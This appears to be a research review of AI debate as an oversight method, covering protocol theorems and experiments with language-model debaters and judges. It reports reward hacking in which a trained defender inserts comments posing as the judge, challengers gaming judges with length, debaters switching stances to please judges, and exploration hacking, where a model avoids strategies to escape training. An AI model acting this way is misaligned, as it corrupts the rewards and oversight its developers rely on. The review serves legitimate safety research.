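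This assumes the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 0.1% of true final claims at random, an honest defender loses at least one of 300 runs 26% of the time. Requiring two losses instead of one to reject a claim would reduce this to about 4%, while a false claim would win at most about 5% of the time.

As with appeals, this wouldn't help if a dishonest challenger could steer every run to a claim the judge gets wrong. But an ordinary program could replace the challenger, which only has to calculate weights and draw at random.

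*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater for computations that consult human judgement. Like the method of resetting a single model, it can handle robust computations. Li and colleagues point out that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every human answer has the same weight. The single-model method also needs the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let the defender split claims during the debate.

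### How much more could returns achieve?

A challenger with full freedom to go back might seem able to manage with far fewer checks, by using what it learned from each one to choose the next. Li and colleagues prove that it can't save much. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, then a verdict that is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ requires at least

$$(1-2\delta)\,\rho^d$$

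consultations of human judgement. For an error of 5% and $\rho^d=64$, that is 58, compared with about 200 runs of the protocol at one check each. The bound applies even if the judge sees the whole argument at once, has an honest challenger's help, and chooses every question in the light of all previous answers.

The proof shows that, however the $m$ questions are chosen, some set of final claims would overturn the conclusion if they were false, but the questions touch that set with probability at most $m/\rho^d$. Unless a question touches it, a liar's false argument looks exactly like a true one.

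The argument with 81 final claims has three necessary parts at each level, so its sensitivity is 3. For an error of 5%, the bound is then 73 consultations, nearly as many as checking all 81 claims. A blind challenger can search such an argument if returns are allowed, but no rule about returns can make the search short.

The bound counts both the challenger's predictions of human judgement and the judge's questions. Doubly-efficient debate can require just one question to the judge, but only because its debaters work through the entire argument.

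The proof also treats human judgement as a black box, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use stronger methods that depend on its inner workings. They leave open whether a better protocol could use a challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the defender.

Researchers disagree about whether work of this kind can make very capable AI safe. In an August 2026 debate with Irving (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, said he expects "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement, but he doesn't treat the theorems as sufficient. The prover-estimator paper lists two unsolved problems: systematic errors in human judgement, and debaters who hide information in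 the way they split up a claim. It also says the wider safety case for debate has "a lot more holes to fill".

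## What have experiments with AI debaters shown?

The theorems assume that debaters play well and that judges follow the rules, but neither assumption is guaranteed to hold in experiments with language models. In these experiments, debate often helps a judge more than advice from one persuasive model does, but the gains vary widely, and some AI judges do worse after reading a debate than before.

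Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. Consultancy imitates training on human feedback when people hear only the system's case. All the experiments restrict what debaters may take back, though none was designed to study retraction.

### Debaters who had to keep their side

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. In one debate, the honest side said US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and the other side said the policy only supported exploratory research. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater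 wrote up to 100 words per round. The human judges weren't experts, and about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

| What the human judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with judges' answers combined by weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate are statistically significant. But the judges who saw debates happened to start well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be a return to chance. Afterwards, they were about nine percentage points more accurate than the judges who saw consultancy, which is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit.

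The effect of debate varied among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% (a drop just short of statistical significance), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84% to 77%. When judges already know most of the answers, a debate can lower their accuracy much more than it can raise it. When Carro and colleagues instructed half the judges to hold a true belief and the other half a false one, accuracy started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained ten percentage points from debate, while GPT-5.2 gained only one.

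In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debaters could not concede or abandon their side, and all their arguments had to follow from the same general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft did exist. The researchers added the second rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. This rule works against some shifts of meaning, but a debater can still swap one argument for another that rests on the same belief. Every debate used both rules, so we can't tell how much either contributed to the results.

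The judges, however, could change their minds. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. This fits the suggestion that judges in varied panels share fewer blind spots.

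### Training in which only the first answer counts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate instead of only prompting them. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

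A model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the defender, which solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the challenger, which criticised the solution. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The defender's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the challenger received the rest. The baseline had no challenger, and the judge read only the solution.

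| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. With the judge alone, the defender's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to write comments posing as the judge or as an approving opponent, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters more than the narrower gap, because on real tasks nobody has the correct answers that would show when to stop training.

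The result depended on limiting the challenger to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the challenger wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate improved the defender's accuracy but the challenger learned to win with spurious criticisms.

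Under their rules, the judge must decide "solely" on the defender's original answer, so a defender who spots its mistake after reading the criticism gains nothing by correcting it. This suits training that aims for a right answer the first time, but it rules out going back in the way that helps in the minimum game. One version gave the defender a rebuttal and told it to argue against the criticism as hard as it could. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped a weakened judge that had no private reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words. Extra turns can therefore be useful even when debaters may not go back.

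The usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, and early in training the challenger often did. By late in training it almost never conceded, whichever prompt it had. Even if six of the eight votes would go to the defender after an objection, the challenger earns 0.25 by objecting and would probably earn less by conceding. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than the baseline.

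The reward also overrode instructions to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the defender to give convincing wrong answers, it did so at first, but training raised its accuracy to a similar peak. They call this a relatively mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one told to deceive.

### Judges who check objections

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when judges ignore correct objections, using five pairs of models with no debate training. A defender solved a programming or logic problem, a challenger decided whether it agreed, and a weaker judge labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the baseline, the defender argued for its own solution without a challenger. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do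 well by accepting everything.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant, and the third shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. In these three pairs, debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions.

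Elasky and colleagues found that for a challenger to help the judge, it had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check its claims. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts as judge, the model did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a challenger, but in only 16–31% with one. With a challenger, it tended to summarise the debate instead.

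Their blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, contrasts two cases. In the first, a program had to decide whether the sizes of all the subtrees in a tree with $n$ points can add up to a given total $s$. The program rejected only totals below $n$. The challenger pointed out that the total is always at least $2n-1$, so with $n=3$ it must be at least 5, but the program would accept 3. The judge worked through this example and changed its verdict to "incorrect". In the second case, the challenger correctly said that a program failed when $n=0$. The judge made a table showing a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code, and confidently rejected the objection.

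The post describes the difference between the pairs as a capability threshold for the judge. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only about 13% of the logic problems by itself and still gained from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the code problems and didn't. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, though, and five pairs are too few to determine a threshold.

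The challenger could agree with the defender, and both could win, so an honest challenger didn't have to object. But neither could switch positions once the debate had started. Removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three successful pairs. Returns also need a later turn, but the experiment didn't test whether they would be useful, because debaters couldn't use later turns to change position.

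### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Many earlier experiments told each debater which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared this with letting a debater choose its own. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, coding and image questions, and four models of varying strength judged.

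When sides were assigned, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Debate also beat the judge answering alone when only the debaters could read the relevant article, except with the weakest judge. When everyone had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge alone.

With chosen sides, judges believed a consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. However, no debater chose its side during these debates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues reused the debates with assigned sides and counted a debater as having chosen its side if that side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. The opponent always had to defend the other answer, and neither debater could change sides after hearing a good reply.

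Letting a debater choose its stance doesn't guarantee that it will choose honestly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models picked one of two stances and had to restate it without altering it. They were more likely to switch from the stance they would normally pick when a description of the judge suggested the judge would disagree with it. A rule against retracting claims doesn't affect this switch, because it happens before the debate begins.

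*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar trade-off between debate and consultancy on claims about Covid and climate. Consultants helped AI judges more than debate did when the consultants were right, but misled the judges more when they were wrong. Judges' accuracy varied less with debate, though GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge still depended on which debater spoke first.

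The first clear success from training debaters also came in 2024, when Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B to win debates against copies of itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The questions were about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained for judging, could see only the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater argued for an assigned answer over two turns. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants produced no such improvement.

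To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant at a time | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most two points, and debates with one turn each were as accurate as those with two. If debaters don't make good use of replies, we shouldn't expect them to make good use of returns either, at least without further training.

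The 2026 training study had defenders write their own solutions instead of defending one of two given answers. It measured whether those solutions improved, not just how accurately the judge assessed them. It also trained for long enough to show that the baseline got worse while debate did not. Experiments that only prompt models can't show this.

### Why training can miss a winning strategy

A model may never learn a winning strategy even if one exists. Reinforcement learning makes the moves that earn more reward more likely, so it can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. Suppose a model would use the winning strategy in one debate out of 1,000, and training samples eight attempts at each question. For about 99.2% of questions, none of the eight attempts would use it.

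A model may fail to learn a strategy even after trying it if the strategy's parts work only in combination. Suppose a defender plays the minimum game before a fallible judge and may return to an earlier choice. It needs two habits to play well: dropping a refuted choice, and adopting the smaller entry that the challenger has just pointed to. With made-up numbers, say it wins 90% of debates with both habits and 50% with neither. With only one, it wins 45%, because it either gives up a claim without offering another or defends two conflicting claims.

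If the model starts out using each habit 5% of the time, independently of the other, then debates in which it drops a refuted choice have a win rate of

$$0.05\times 90\%+0.95\times 45\%\approx 47\%,$$

compared with about 50% for debates in which it doesn't. The same holds for the other habit. Training therefore makes both habits rarer, and the model settles at a 50% win rate, although a 90% strategy is available. If it starts out using each habit 20% of the time, the comparison is 54% against 49%, and training leads it to the better strategy.

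The 50% outcome is a local equilibrium, in which a debater can't improve its results with a small change but could with a large one. Theorems about debate usually describe global equilibria, in which no change of any size by one debater would improve its results, but training may stop at a local one.

A winning strategy works against every opponent, but training also rewards strategies that work only against the current one, including tricks that the current judge misses. To separate knowing the truth from being able to convince a judge of it, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward one challenger for classifying solutions correctly and another for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The first learned to classify solutions reasonably well. The second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade to reward good arguments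 reliably.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which the challenger estimates probabilities instead of finding the flaw. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the claims. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the challenger to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. After every fifth batch, they trained the defender to reach right answers and expose bad estimates. As a baseline, they ran the same kind of debate without training.

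Neither side clearly learned anything. With the smallest model, the challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend. The defender's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the defender split its claim into parts that had little to do with the claim, and the challenger gave each part a probability close to one half. As in the original protocol, the debate followed one path, and the debaters could not return to a part they had left.

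Guan and Hou conclude that "equilibrium incentives do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria" and argue that the problem is structural, not just a matter of scale. The conclusion is sound in general, but their experiment can't establish that the problem is structural. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable judging among their limitations, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Since the defender hardly changed, the experiment shows that learning failed to start, not that it leads to a bad equilibrium.

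They also simplified the game. Their challenger gave a separate probability for each part instead of one for every combination, and its reward depended only on the accuracy of these estimates, not on the defender's losses. The prover-estimator theorem doesn't cover that version. Guan and Hou suggest first making the judge reliable, then training the challenger alone, then training both sides together. If this staged training also failed with larger models, that would be much stronger evidence for their diagnosis.

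### What a safety case would need

The UK AI Security Institute had already identified training as a weak point. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe enough to do AI research inside a company. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
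2. Near such an equilibrium, the system rarely gives wrong answers.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To support the first claim, a developer would have to show that debaters with realistic computing power can reach a global equilibrium, that training has converged, and that it has converged near a global equilibrium rather than a merely local one. Convergence is the easiest of these to check, because the developer can see rewards levelling off. But rewards would also level off for the defender in the two-habits example while it was stuck at 50%.

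For the third, Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence. Fast algorithms exist for similar games that are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is far larger. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. One proposed check is to stop training the defender and keep training the challenger against it. If the defender's reward doesn't fall, the defender probably wasn't avoiding good strategies. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

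The second claim has a gap directly relevant to retraction. Prover-estimator debate doesn't stop a debater from changing the meaning of a term between parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last part may not notice. Better training wouldn't fix this, because even a debater who plays the game well could do it. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

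### A test of retraction itself

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only whether debaters may retract what they have said. Allowing draws changes the rewards, and removing rebuttals takes away information as well as the chance to go back. A direct test would vary the freedom to return and the freedom to reinterpret separately. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater would face these rules:

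| | Meanings fixed | Meanings free |
|---|---|---|
| **No returns** | keeps its argument about displacement, and "the iceberg" means the same thing throughout | keeps its argument, but may decide later whether "the iceberg" includes the air |
| **Returns allowed** | may openly drop the argument and try another, but can't change what either one meant | may do both |

To fix meanings, the test would use cross-examination, in which the opponent questions saved copies of the debater and their answers bind it. Where meanings are free, the opponent could put the same questions to the current debater, who knows which part of the argument is in dispute. A debater allowed to withdraw an argument could replace it with a different one for the same answer, perhaps up to three times, but the judge would still see the withdrawn argument.

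Every debate would need the same total number of words, because otherwise returns might seem to help only by giving the judge more to read. The questions should have known answers and several possible lines of argument, including some dead ends. The honest side should defend a claim in half the debates and attack one in the other half, because returns can help defenders of both true and false claims.

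Each of the four sets of rules would be tested with the honest side stronger than its opponent, equal to it and weaker, making twelve conditions. Two models of different strength are enough, because they can swap sides for the unequal debates and face copies of themselves for the equal ones. If returns mainly make up for limited foresight, they should help a weaker honest defender more, because a stronger one will more often choose a good line at the start. If free meanings mainly help deception, they should lower accuracy most when the dishonest side is stronger. Accuracy should be reported separately for true and false claims, since a rule that makes judges accept more of both could leave overall accuracy unchanged.

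Experiments with prompted models could give a first answer, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues warn that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may handicap the dishonest side. Prompted models also have no practice debating under unfamiliar rules. A second stage would therefore train separate debaters under each set of rules, then freeze one side and keep training the other to see whether either had missed a better strategy.

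The experiment would need about 1,250 independent debates per condition, or 15,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. That is realistic with AI judges, since Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from them. A smaller version with human judges could keep the four sets of rules and test only the case in which the honest side is weaker.
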